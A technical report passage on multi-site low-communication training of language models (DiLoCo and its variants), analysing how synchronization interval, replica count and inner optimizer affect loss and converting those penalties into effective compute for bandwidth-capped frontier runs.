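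Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* used different text for its smallest model than for the larger ones. The perplexities above appear to come from runs of about 10 billion tokens, or 7 per parameter. Charles and colleagues used 20 per parameter, so their larger models trained on proportionally more text, while the best batch size grew only with roughly the square root of model size. A model ten times as large therefore took about three times as many steps and, at the same interval, had three times as many exchanges.

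Large models may therefore tolerate long intervals partly because they train for longer. If so, the total number of exchanges in a run matters more than the number of steps between them. None of these tests separates the effect of model size from the effect of longer training. The distinction matters for tight bandwidth caps, where estimates must extrapolate far beyond the experiments.

A 1 Gbit/s cap requires an interval of 250 steps between synchronizations (H = 250) for the 405-billion-parameter model. Intervals that long have been tested on much smaller models. Charles and colleagues used H = 300 in a sweep of models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, about 170 times fewer than 405 billion, but only H = 30 for their models with 4 and 10 billion. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* used H = 1,000 at 1.5 billion parameters, and Douillard and colleagues used H = 2,000 at 150 million.

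Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design has a much longer interval, about 9,200 steps at 25 Gbit/s, or 2,300 with four-bit numbers. Even at H = 9,200, the run would have nearly 200 exchanges, almost as many as Horoi and colleagues had at H = 30. The penalty could be modest if it depends on the number of exchanges, but if it depends on drift over thousands of steps, no experiment has tested intervals close enough to these to give an estimate.

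### Damage that evaluation loss might miss

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on conversations and tasks. Two models with similar pretraining losses could respond differently to this post-training, so a small increase in loss might accompany a larger drop in the finished assistant's quality.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports such damage in a model trained with nanochat, an open-source project that trains a small chat model from start to finish for about $100. Eight replicas trained a model with 550 million parameters at H = 100, followed by chat training at H = 30. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the finished model scored 24.7%, about the 25% expected from random guessing, while data-parallel training gave 33.0%. On an easier science test, the scores were 24.0% and 43.6%.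 Switching to data-parallel training after pretraining didn't help, and Acker and colleagues conclude that drift had irreversibly damaged the model's internal representations.

A simpler explanation is that Acker and colleagues' DiLoCo model was already much worse after pretraining, with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher. In the tuned experiments by Charles and colleagues, a model of the same size with eight replicas had a penalty of only 0.045 at H = 30. Acker and colleagues' longer interval probably accounts for some of the difference, but they also took their outer settings from that work instead of tuning them. Those settings were for AdamW, while nanochat uses both AdamW and Muon. Their experiment shows that post-training did not repair a poor base model, but it does not test for hidden damage, which would require comparing models with equal losses.

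*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* comes closer to such a test. Google's researchers took 5-billion-parameter models from their failure simulations, which had nearly equal benchmark scores, and gave them all the same light post-training. These are the scores afterwards:

| Pretraining | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GMMLU (multilingual) | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
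| Data-parallel | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The researchers describe the models as comparable, which is fair on average, but some benchmark scores differ widely. On GSM8K, DiLoCo scored 11.6 points higher than the data-parallel run without failures and 4.9 points higher with them. The two DiLoCo runs differ by 6.7 points, so much of the apparent gain in math may be noise. The drop in MMLU-Pro is smaller but occurred in both runs. The test has about 12,000 questions, too many for luck on individual questions to explain a drop of almost three points. The drop could come from ordinary variation between training runs or from a real weakness in knowledge, and a single data-parallel run is not enough to tell which.

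The Google result deserves more weight than the nanochat one because its model was nine times larger, trained on far more text and carefully tuned. The Google result makes a general collapse after low-communication pretraining unlikely, but it covers only a short interval of 24 steps between exchanges. Developers who need hundreds of steps between exchanges have no well-tuned post-training comparison.

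### Longer training runs

Most of these experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, far below what some recent open models use. If the penalty built up over a run, small experiments would underestimate it. Google's researchers tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter model on up to 1.3 trillion tokens, or 650 per parameter, with eight replicas and H = 24:

| Training tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data-parallel | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
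|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The score differences are too small to establish the paper's conclusion that its method overtakes data-parallel training as the token budget grows. Just changing how the 2-billion-parameter model was split into fragments moved the text average by 1 point and the vision average by 2. But the scores show no sign of a penalty that grows with longer training.

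Charles and colleagues found the same with evaluation loss. They trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters on 20, 80 and 320 tokens per parameter, with one, two or four replicas. The relationship between the methods stayed essentially the same at all three token budgets, even though they didn't retune the settings for the longer runs.

Given these results, it is reasonable to assume that the penalties measured in short runs also hold for heavily trained models, at least when sites synchronize about every 25 to 30 steps. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that covers bandwidth caps as low as about 10 Gbit/s, or 2.5 Gbit/s with four-bit numbers.

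## How model quality changes as more sites take part

Splitting a run among more sites lowers the model's quality even if the sites exchange updates at the same interval. Charles and colleagues measured this effect in their main experiment by training models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight replicas, always with H = 30. All runs of one model size used the same number of tokens, so adding replicas divided the work without adding compute. They tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination of model size and replica count. For two larger models, with 4 and 10 billion parameters, they predicted these settings from the smaller runs.

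The table gives the loss for ordinary data-parallel training and the difference for each number of DiLoCo replicas:

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.003 | +0.023 | +0.069 | +0.136 |
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.005 | +0.015 | +0.046 | +0.098 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.069 |
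| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.007 | +0.004 | +0.024 | +0.057 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.008 | +0.004 | +0.020 | +0.045 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.009 | +0.004 | +0.012 | +0.033 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.009 | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.025 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.005 | −0.004 | +0.006 | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.004 | −0.004 | +0.006 | not run |

With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in data-parallel training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Two replicas did slightly better than data-parallel training from 2.4 billion parameters upward. Four replicas stayed about 0.3% worse in the three largest models. (The paper prints +0.18% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but its own losses give +0.27%.)

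Horoi and colleagues used different text and found closely matching penalties. With eight replicas, the penalty was 0.069 at 178 million parameters and 0.042 at 512 million, compared with 0.069 and 0.045 in the nearest rows of the table.

### Does the penalty vanish in larger models?

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves faster with model size than data-parallel training does. If so, the penalty would eventually turn into a gain for any number of replicas. They fitted a separate power law to the losses for each method:

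$$L(N) \approx A\,N^{\alpha}$$

For data-parallel training, A is 18.129 and α is −0.0953. For four replicas, A is 19.762 and α is −0.0992, so the curve starts higher but falls faster. The two curves cross at

$$N = \left(\frac{19.762}{18.129}\right)^{1/(0.0992-0.0953)} \approx 4\ \text{billion parameters}$$

The same calculation gives a crossing point of 2.5 billion parameters for two replicas, which matches the table, and 9.6 billion for eight. But for four replicas at 10 billion parameters, the predicted loss was 0.36% lower than in data-parallel training, while the actual loss was 0.29% higher.

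The fits are too coarse for this purpose. They predict a data-parallel loss of 2.02 at 10 billion parameters, but the actual loss was 2.09, an error more than ten times the penalty in question. A pure power law falls toward zero, while the true curve flattens because real text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove. The crossing point is also so sensitive to the exponents that rounding them to four decimal places can move it anywhere between 2.3 and 7.2 billion parameters.

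More flexible formulas with a constant term were more accurate in a test on the 2.4-billion-parameter models. The best one was still off by 0.25% on average, about as much as the penalty for four replicas.

Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all the DiLoCo runs together:

$$L(N,M) \approx 19.226\,N^{-0.0985}M^{0.0116}$$

In the joint formula, the effect of M doesn't depend on N, so eight replicas have a loss 8<sup>0.0116</sup> = 1.024 times that of one replica, a penalty of 2.4%, at every model size. The measured penalty fell from 4.0% at 35 million parameters to 1.5% at 2.4 billion, so the formula misses the trend that matters here. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it predicts a loss 2.4% higher with eight replicas than with one, while the separate fits predict a loss 1.6% lower.

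The 10-billion-parameter runs don't settle how adding replicas affects model quality either, because their settings came from fits and weren't tuned. With one replica, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.103 using settings from the separate fits and 2.086 using settings from the joint fit. That difference of 0.017 is nearly three times the increase in loss from using four replicas.

The penalty follows a steadier trend when several replicas are compared with one DiLoCo replica, which is also the fairer baseline for judging a link cap. It then falls roughly as the inverse cube root of model size, so a model ten times as large has a little under half the penalty. For eight replicas, the penalty was 0.139 at 35 million parameters. At 2.4 billion, the cube-root rule predicts 0.034, which matches the measured value. For four replicas at 10 billion, it predicts 0.011, and the measured value was 0.010. Against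 this baseline, the penalty for four replicas did not level off. It appeared to only because one replica's lead over data-parallel training narrowed from 0.009 to 0.004 in the untuned runs.

If the rule continued to hold, eight replicas would raise the loss of a 405-billion-parameter model by about 0.006. If the improvement stopped at 2.4 billion parameters, the increase would be 0.034. The evidence supports a penalty in this range at H = 30 and gives no good reason to expect a gain.

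### Why each extra replica helps less

With M replicas, each one processes 1/M of the batch per step, so the random variation in its gradient is √M times as large as in data-parallel training. Developers can partly compensate by using a larger total batch. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best total batch size grows with about the cube root of M. Going from one replica to eight therefore roughly doubles the total batch, and each replica processes about a quarter as much data per step as the single replica did.

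*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified version of DiLoCo that uses plain SGD for both optimizers. Adding replicas always helps if the batch size per replica stays fixed. If the total batch size stays fixed instead, several replicas produce more noise than one at the same learning rates.

After many noisy steps, the replicas' outer gradients point in largely unrelated directions. Douillard and colleagues measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It started at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of the run and ended at about −0.1. It was lower for larger models.

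Perpendicular vectors largely cancel when the sites average them. If M outer gradients all have length r, and each pair has cosine similarity c, their average has length

$$\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert = r\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\,c}{M}}$$

With c = 0 this is r/√M, so the average of four outer gradients is half as long as each one, and the average of 16 is a quarter as long.

Averaging the outer gradients preserves the part they all share and shrinks the rest, so a shorter average doesn't mean that the replicas' learning has canceled out. If c is 0.01 and there are eight replicas, the shared part is a tenth as long as each outer gradient but 27% as long as the average. A developer can compensate for the shorter average by raising the outer learning rate, and the best rate did rise with M in the experiments.

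The lasting loss in model quality comes from DiLoCo averaging across replicas only after each replica's optimizer has acted on its own noisy gradient. Data-parallel training averages the gradients first, which removes much of the noise before the optimizer takes a step. The two orders aren't equivalent because AdamW rescales every entry of the update by the size of recent gradients.

*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* separates this effect from drift by averaging the replicas after every step. In a 178-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, the loss with eight replicas was still 0.052 higher than with data-parallel training, compared with 0.072 higher when the replicas were averaged every 30 steps (H = 30). With 64 replicas, the gaps were 0.277 and 0.328, respectively. The two sets of runs used different outer optimizers, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of how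 much drift contributes, but most of the gap seems to arise even when replicas have no time to drift apart.

The paper also shows why this noise is so harmful. AdamW concentrates it in a few directions where a small random error raises the loss far more than the same error would elsewhere. With eight replicas, the loss curved 86 to 170 times as sharply along the noisiest direction as along a random one. With 64 replicas, it curved 460 to 730 times as sharply.

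### Restoring the length of the combined update

Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this shrinkage by averaging lengths and directions separately. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's researchers call the method radial-directional averaging and define it as

$$\text{RDA} = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\right)\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\Delta_i}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}$$

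If two replicas have outer gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the plain average is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71. Radial-directional averaging gives (0.71, 0.71), which points the same way but has length 1, the same as each replica's gradient. Developers therefore don't have to retune the outer optimizer whenever the number of replicas changes. Sending the lengths adds less than 0.05% to the traffic.

The researchers kept plain averaging for the embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, because its outer gradients were often not close to perpendicular. They compared the methods on a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens:

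| Replicas | Method for the rest of the model | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Plain average | 54.1 | 34.2 |
| 8 | Radial-directional | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 16 | Plain average | 52.7 | 28.2 |
| 16 | Radial-directional | 54.5 | 33.6 |

The method helped much more with 16 replicas than with eight, as expected if plain averaging makes the outer step too short. Raising the outer learning rate would presumably give part of the same gain.

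Even with radial-directional averaging, 16 replicas did somewhat worse than eight. The researchers trained the same model with two to 16 replicas under three conditions: without hardware failures, and with the simulated failures of 1.2 and 2.4 million chips. Averaged over the three conditions, the scores were:

| Replicas | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.6 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
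| 16 | 53.9 | 34.3 |

The scores did not visibly decline with up to eight replicas. With 16, the text score fell by about one point and the vision score by nearly three. The paper suggests that larger models and longer training would reduce the decline, which fits the trend in the loss measurements, but it tests 16 replicas only at this model size.

Training runs with eight replicas went up to 9 billion parameters and 141 billion tokens, and their benchmark scores were comparable to those of data-parallel training at every size. The result also held for mixture-of-experts models, where it was less certain in advance because these models need to spread tokens evenly over their experts, and each replica can balance only its own share of the data. One such model, with 2.8 billion active parameters, averaged 67.9 on text benchmarks and 55.1 on vision benchmarks, against 68.4 and 54.9 for data-parallel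 training. Benchmark scores are noisier than evaluation loss, so these comparisons could easily fail to show a 1% increase in loss.

### From 16 to 128 replicas

Researchers went well beyond 16 replicas only in 2026, and with small models. Horoi and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model on up to 128 replicas at H = 30. With all 128, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than that of data-parallel training. Their own version, IsoLoCo, evens out the strength of the different directions in the averaged outer gradient and reduced the penalty to 9.7%. (Google's researchers tried the same kind of correction and found that it did worse than plain or radial-directional averaging. They suggest that it suits replicas that have trained alone for longer.)

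In these experiments, each doubling beyond eight replicas multiplied DiLoCo's penalty against a single replica by 1.5 to 1.8. The penalty was smaller in a 512-million-parameter model (0.233 with 64 replicas, compared with 0.326 in the smaller model), although part of the improvement may come from using a total batch four times as large.

A different inner optimizer can remove much of this penalty. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* compares AdamW and Muon with SOAP and a variant of SPlus, two optimizers that spread the noise more evenly over all directions. Both first rotate each update so that its entries are roughly uncorrelated. SOAP then rescales every entry, while SPlus keeps only its sign. The table gives the data-parallel loss of a 512-million-parameter model with each optimizer, and how much the loss rises with more replicas at H = 30:

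| Inner optimizer | Data-parallel loss | 8 replicas | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | +0.045 | +0.080 | +0.139 | +0.235 | +0.312 |
| Muon | 2.586 | +0.029 | +0.051 | +0.091 | +0.152 | +0.201 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | +0.016 | +0.035 | +0.055 | +0.086 | +0.113 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 0.000 | +0.008 | +0.015 | +0.036 | +0.053 |

With 96 replicas, AdamW's loss is 12% higher than its own single-site result, while SPlus's is only 2% higher. But a developer with one site would choose SOAP, which reaches a loss of 2.563. The best loss with eight replicas is 0.016 higher than that, and the gap grows to 0.035 with 16, 0.083 with 64 and 0.100 with 96. With eight replicas, the gap is still only about a third of AdamW's. SOAP and SPlus both need more memory than Muon, but this matters less when each replica can use a whole datacenter of chips.

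The AdamW row includes an adjustment that earlier DiLoCo experiments lacked. It makes AdamW's running average of squared gradients span more steps as each replica's batch shrinks, so the average still covers the same number of tokens. In a separate test with 64 replicas, this adjustment alone lowered the loss by about 1.2%.

The largest model in any of these comparisons comes from Thérien and colleagues, who tested MuLoCo, the version of DiLoCo that uses Muon as the inner optimizer. They tuned it on models with 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, using one to 16 replicas. MuLoCo's penalty grew with the number of replicas, but with more than two it was smaller than DiLoCo's, even when they compared each method with data-parallel training that used the same inner optimizer. They then extrapolated the settings to train a 15-billion-parameter model. With 16 replicas, MuLoCo nearly matched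 its single-replica result and equaled data-parallel AdamW on benchmarks. The single-replica comparison is more informative, because Muon outperforms AdamW even at a single site. That comparison suggests that the penalty for 16 sites keeps shrinking as models grow well beyond the sizes in the table.

### A few large sites and thousands of small ones

Dividing training across two to eight large datacenters reduces model quality only slightly at H = 30. With twenty sites, the penalty for a 2.4-billion-parameter model would rise from 0.034 at eight replicas to between 0.06 and 0.07, if it grows with each doubling at the rate found in Horoi and colleagues' results. Under the cube-root rule, the twenty-site penalty would be about 0.01 at 405 billion parameters. These figures assume AdamW. A better inner optimizer could lower them, while a cap on link bandwidth that forces a much longer synchronization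 interval would raise them.

If 1,000 small sites each trained one replica and shared a batch of 63 million tokens, each replica would get 63,000 tokens per step, a thousandth of what data-parallel training uses for the same update. No published experiment here goes beyond 128 replicas. Extending both trends to 1,000 replicas of a 405-billion-parameter model gives a penalty of roughly 0.1 to 0.4, at least ten times the figure for 20 sites. This calculation goes much too far beyond the measurements to be a forecast, but the penalty is large even under its optimistic assumption about model size.

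Each site also needs enough memory to hold a full replica. At 16 bits per number, the parameters and optimizer state of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 19 Tbit, or 2.4 terabytes. Sites with less memory could split the layers of one replica between them, but they would then have to send data over the slow links at every training step.

A developer could avoid both problems by joining neighboring small sites into a few groups, each of which synchronizes at every step and acts as one replica. A thousand sites in ten groups would have the same quality penalty as ten replicas. This works only if the links within each group are fast, so a bandwidth cap on links between sites would largely prevent it unless the cap exempted short links.

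## Converting the penalties into effective compute

A 1% increase in evaluation loss is equivalent to losing much more than 1% of the training compute. Loss falls slowly as training runs grow, so a developer needs a lot of extra training to make up for even a small increase.

### From loss to compute

In the data-parallel runs of Charles and colleagues, loss fell in proportion to N<sup>−0.0953</sup>, where N is the number of parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, compute C grows with the square of N, so the exponent for compute is half as large:

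$$L \propto C^{-0.048}$$

To make up for an increase in loss, compute has to grow by the factor

$$k = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta \ln L}{0.048}\right)$$

where Δ ln L is the natural logarithm of the higher loss divided by the lower one. For a 1% increase, Δ ln L is 0.00995 and k is 1.23, so the developer needs 23% more compute.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also defines a compute multiplier as the ratio of the compute two methods need to reach the same loss. The effective-compute multiplier q of a multi-site run is 1/k.

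With eight replicas, the 2.4-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.351, compared with 2.326 for data-parallel training. Δ ln L is 0.0107, so k is 1.25 and q is 0.80. The run therefore used about 25% more compute than data-parallel training would need to reach the same loss. With four replicas, the 10-billion-parameter model reached 2.096, compared with 2.090 for data-parallel training, so the extra compute is about 6%.

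This calculation gives the data-parallel compute that would match DiLoCo's loss, which is 20% less than the eight-replica run used. DiLoCo needs 25% more compute to match data-parallel training if its loss falls equally fast with compute. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss fell slightly faster, which would lower the 25% to 23%.

### Loss that no model can remove

The conversion depends on how steeply loss falls with compute at a given model size, and the curve flattens as models grow. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, data-parallel loss fell in proportion to C<sup>−0.034</sup>. Using that exponent instead of −0.048 raises the estimate of the extra compute needed for four replicas at 10 billion parameters from 6% to about 9%.

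To allow for text that no model can predict, the standard formula, which *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) also uses, adds a constant called the irreducible loss. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula is approximately

$$L = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

where E is the irreducible loss and a and b are fitted to the data. The conversion becomes

$$k = \left(\frac{L_{\text{multi-site}} - E}{L_{\text{single-site}} - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

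The same small difference now counts for more, because it is a larger share of the loss that training can still remove. But b also has to be refitted, and it rises as E rises. With E = 1, b is about 0.074, and the curve passes within about 0.011 of all nine data-parallel losses that Charles and colleagues published. With E = 1.5, b is about 0.108, and the fit is worse, missing the smallest model by 0.06. The two examples then cost:

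| Method of conversion | Eight replicas, 2.4 billion parameters | Four replicas, 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without a constant | 25% | 6% |
| Slope from the next smaller model | 26% | 9% |
| E = 1, refitted | 29% | 8% |
| E = 1.5, refitted | 32% | 10% |

Subtracting a constant E without refitting the exponent gives a badly wrong answer. With E = 1.5 and the old exponent of 0.048, the calculated penalty for four replicas would be 24%.

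The choice of formula matters more for larger models because they have less reducible loss left. For the same reason, the gap in loss can shrink without the compute penalty shrinking. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if two methods share the same exponent and irreducible loss, the compute multiplier between them is the same at every scale, even though the difference in loss goes to zero. The multiplier it measured for two architectures ranged from 1.13 to 1.29 across four scales, with no trend.

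DiLoCo's compute penalty seems to fall with model size. Eight replicas needed about 2.3 times as much compute as a single DiLoCo replica at 35 million parameters, 1.6 times at 335 million and 1.36 times at 2.4 billion.

### Eight sites and 10,000 sites

Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. It also estimates that, "naively", 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as centralized training. The sixfold figure follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5<sup>4.4</sup> is about 6.

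The joint formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs gives higher costs. In that formula, loss is proportional to N<sup>−0.0985</sup>M<sup>0.0116</sup>. To cancel the effect of M replicas, compute has to grow by

$$k = M^{\,2\times 0.0116/0.0985} \approx M^{0.236}$$

which is 1.6 for eight replicas and almost 9 for 10,000. These are the estimates side by side:

| Basis | Eight replicas | 10,000 replicas |
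|---|---|---|
| Measured at 2.4 billion parameters, against data-parallel | 1.25 | – |
| Measured at 2.4 billion parameters, against one DiLoCo replica | 1.36 | – |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 | 6 |
| Joint formula | 1.6 | almost 9 |

All four rows rest on the same experiments. The first two differ because one uses data-parallel training as its baseline and the other uses a single DiLoCo replica, which is stronger. Epoch AI and the joint formula also use the single replica. The joint formula gives a higher estimate because it assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size, so the larger penalties measured on small models raise its estimate for large ones. Epoch AI cites the loss tables without showing its calculation, but its figure of 1.5 is about what the tables give for a model with 550 million parameters. For a frontier model, 1.36 is the better starting point.

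The figures for 10,000 replicas are extrapolated from runs with at most eight, and later experiments with more replicas show that such extrapolations can greatly underestimate the penalty. Horoi and colleagues found that a 512-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.863 with 64 replicas, compared with 2.630 with one. With the exponent of 0.048, this difference is equivalent to a sixfold reduction in effective compute, while the joint formula predicts a 2.7-fold reduction. At 178 million parameters, the reduction with 128 replicas was about 27-fold, while the formula predicts only 3.1-fold.

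Better optimizers and larger models reduce the penalty. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* reports a loss of 2.663 for 96 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model trained with the SPlus optimizer. The best single-site result was 2.563, so the compute penalty was about 2.2-fold, less than the 2.9-fold that the joint formula predicts. With 10,000 replicas sharing a batch of 63 million tokens, each would process only 6,300 tokens per step, or about three text samples of the length used in these experiments. No measured trend covers that situation, so neither 6-fold nor 9-fold is a usable forecast.

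The estimate for a few large sites is much firmer, although it still needs an assumption about model size. If the loss penalty for eight replicas keeps falling with the cube root of model size, it will be about 0.006 at 405 billion parameters. That corresponds to 9% more compute without an irreducible loss and 14% more with E = 1. A more cautious assumption is that the multiplier stops improving at 2.4 billion parameters and remains 1.36. Together these assumptions put q between about 0.74 and 0.92 for eight sites that synchronize every 30 steps. (Holding the loss penalty itself constant at 0.034 would be too pessimistic. The cost would then rise to between 1.6-fold and twofold at 405 billion parameters, reversing the measured trend.)

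### The full estimate

The full estimate combines the penalties for idle chips and lost quality:

$$C_{\text{effective}} = C_{\text{nominal}} \times U \times q$$

Nominal compute is the amount of compute the same chips would perform in the same time at a single site. U is utilization, calculated the same way as for idle time, and q is the quality multiplier.

Suppose eight sites train the 405-billion-parameter model with a step time of 26 seconds, H = 30 and a link cap of 10 Gbit/s. At 16 bits per parameter, each site has to send 1.75 × 6.48 = 11.3 Tbit per exchange. This takes 1,134 seconds, while the 30 inner steps take 780. Even with full overlap, U is 780/1,134 = 0.69. With the cautious q of 0.74, effective compute is 0.69 × 0.74 = 51% of nominal compute. A 100-day run would therefore produce the model that a single site with the same total number of chips could train in 51 days.

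Rounding the outer gradients to four bits cuts the time for an exchange to 284 seconds. The exchange can then easily finish while the chips are computing, so U can approach 1, which recovers almost a third of the chips' time. In Google's compression test, four-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.09%, which would take about 2% more compute to offset. Effective compute is then about 0.74 × 0.98 = 73% of nominal compute.

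Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator at MIRI that splits the quality multiplier into more parts:

$$\eta = \eta_H \times \eta_{\text{comp}} \times \eta_{\text{rep}} \times \eta_{\text{act}}$$

The four factors cover the synchronization interval, compression of the updates, the number of replicas, and compression of intermediate results when several sites share one replica. For the interval, Rahman uses

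$$\eta_H = 1 - \alpha\log_{10} H$$

with α of about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters, so H = 50 gives 0.91. Compressing the updates 150-fold costs another 1%. The number of replicas matters most in most of the simulated runs, with factors from 0.15 to 0.90.

Rahman multiplies the result by a further factor when sites have too little memory for a model of the best size. In one scenario, 34 sites with 16 chips each train a 160-billion-parameter model on seven times the ideal number of tokens per parameter. This lowers their effective compute from 10<sup>25</sup> to 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The correction matters for small hidden sites but not for datacenters that can hold any model a developer wants to train. Rahman also points out that the correction exaggerates the loss from moderate overtraining, since developers often choose smaller models because they are cheaper to run.

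For small numbers of sites, the simulator predicts larger penalties than the measurements suggest. It gives seven sites training a 160-billion-parameter model a multiplier of 0.60, equivalent to needing 1.7 times as much compute. In the measurements, eight replicas needed 1.36 times as much compute with a model less than a sixtieth of that size, and the penalty was falling as models grew. Rahman describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic. They extend results from at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters by a factor of up to 250 in replicas and 300 in model size. Rahman is less sure of the conversion from loss to compute, where an error could make distributed training look better or worse than it is.

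### Penalties that overlap or interact

Multiplying U by q is safe if developers measure q at the interval, compression and number of replicas they will use. Splitting q into separately measured factors is riskier.

Multiplying penalties can count the same one twice. In tests by Horoi and colleagues at 178 million parameters, eight replicas at H = 30 needed 1.8 times as much compute as one replica, and eight replicas at H = 240 needed 2.5 times as much as data-parallel training. Multiplying the two gives 4.4, but the second figure already includes the effect of having eight replicas. Comparing eight replicas at H = 240 directly with one replica gives 2.7. The factor for the longer interval has to come from comparing H = 240 with H = 30 at the same number of replicas, which gives 1.5.

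Combining a long synchronization interval with strong compression can also raise the loss more than their separate penalties predict. When Sarfi and colleagues used SparseLoCo to send 3.12% of the entries every 15 steps, the loss was 2.70. Lengthening the interval from 15 to 100 steps raised DiLoCo's loss by 4%. With the same increase, SparseLoCo's loss at 100 steps would have been about 2.81, but it was 2.96. Multiplying the separate penalties would therefore have underestimated the compute needed by a factor of about three. Short test runs probably exaggerate this interaction, but a developer who needs both a long interval and strong compression should test them together.

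Rahman's own results show a similar interaction. For the same model size, two sites at H = 18 get a multiplier of 0.80, and 16 sites at H = 2 get 0.82. The simulator's penalty for extra replicas must therefore depend strongly on the interval, even though the formula has a separate factor for each.

The gains from separate improvements don't always multiply either. Horoi and colleagues found that with eight replicas, evening out the averaged outer gradient and switching the inner optimizer to Muon each lowered the loss by more than 2%, equivalent to using about 1.5 times as much compute. Combining them gave a loss within about 0.7% of the loss from either one alone, because both correct the same imbalance in the updates.

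### Choosing a fair comparison

Small differences in loss convert into large amounts of compute, so a poor baseline can change the answer completely. The 96-replica run with SPlus shows how much depends on the choice:

| Single-site baseline | Loss | Cost of 96 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 1.14-fold |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 1.5-fold |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.2-fold |

The comparison with SPlus isolates the effect of splitting the run. For the effect of a link cap, the right baseline is SOAP, the best optimizer for a single site. (These figures leave out the optimizers' own arithmetic.)

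Poor tuning distorts the result in the same way. For one DiLoCo replica at 10 billion parameters, the results from Charles and colleagues' two sets of predicted settings differ by the equivalent of 19% of the compute, so the 6% measured for four replicas is weak evidence by itself.

The baseline should also include the outer optimizer, since it improves training at a single site too. Charles and colleagues found a gain worth about 8% of the compute at 2.4 billion parameters. On the same collection of web text, Kallusky and colleagues found gains equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.4 to 1.69, with models of up to a billion parameters. Much of the difference may be due to Kallusky and colleagues' baseline, which used a batch of 524,000 tokens and the same learning rate for every model size, whereas Charles and colleagues tuned both. Charles and colleagues also found that data-parallel training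 loses quality quickly when the batch is too large, while one-replica DiLoCo hardly does.

How much a multi-site frontier run loses depends on the size of this gain, which is uncertain. If the outer optimizer saves a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 at that scale, as Kallusky and colleagues found in Meta's larger runs, a multi-site run that only matches data-parallel training loses that whole factor compared with the best single-site run. If the gain is 8%, matching data-parallel training is nearly as good as having no link cap.

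Speedups read from training curves can also be misleading. In one 300-million-parameter run, Kallusky and colleagues' method reached the baseline's final loss after 78% of the steps, a speedup of 1.28. Fits to completed runs gave 1.4 to 1.69. Loss usually falls quickly near the end of training as the learning rate drops, so a small saving in steps can correspond to a larger saving in compute. Comparing completed runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, is more reliable.

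Mixing comparisons at equal time with comparisons at equal compute can make a penalty look like a gain. In the original DiLoCo experiments, eight replicas appear to need about 13% less compute for the same result when compared with data-parallel training that uses the same compute and number of steps. They appear to need about 17% more when compared with data-parallel training that spreads the same compute over eight times as many steps with smaller batches. The first comparison suits a developer who wants to finish quickly and would use all the chips at once. The second measures how much the model learns per unit of compute.

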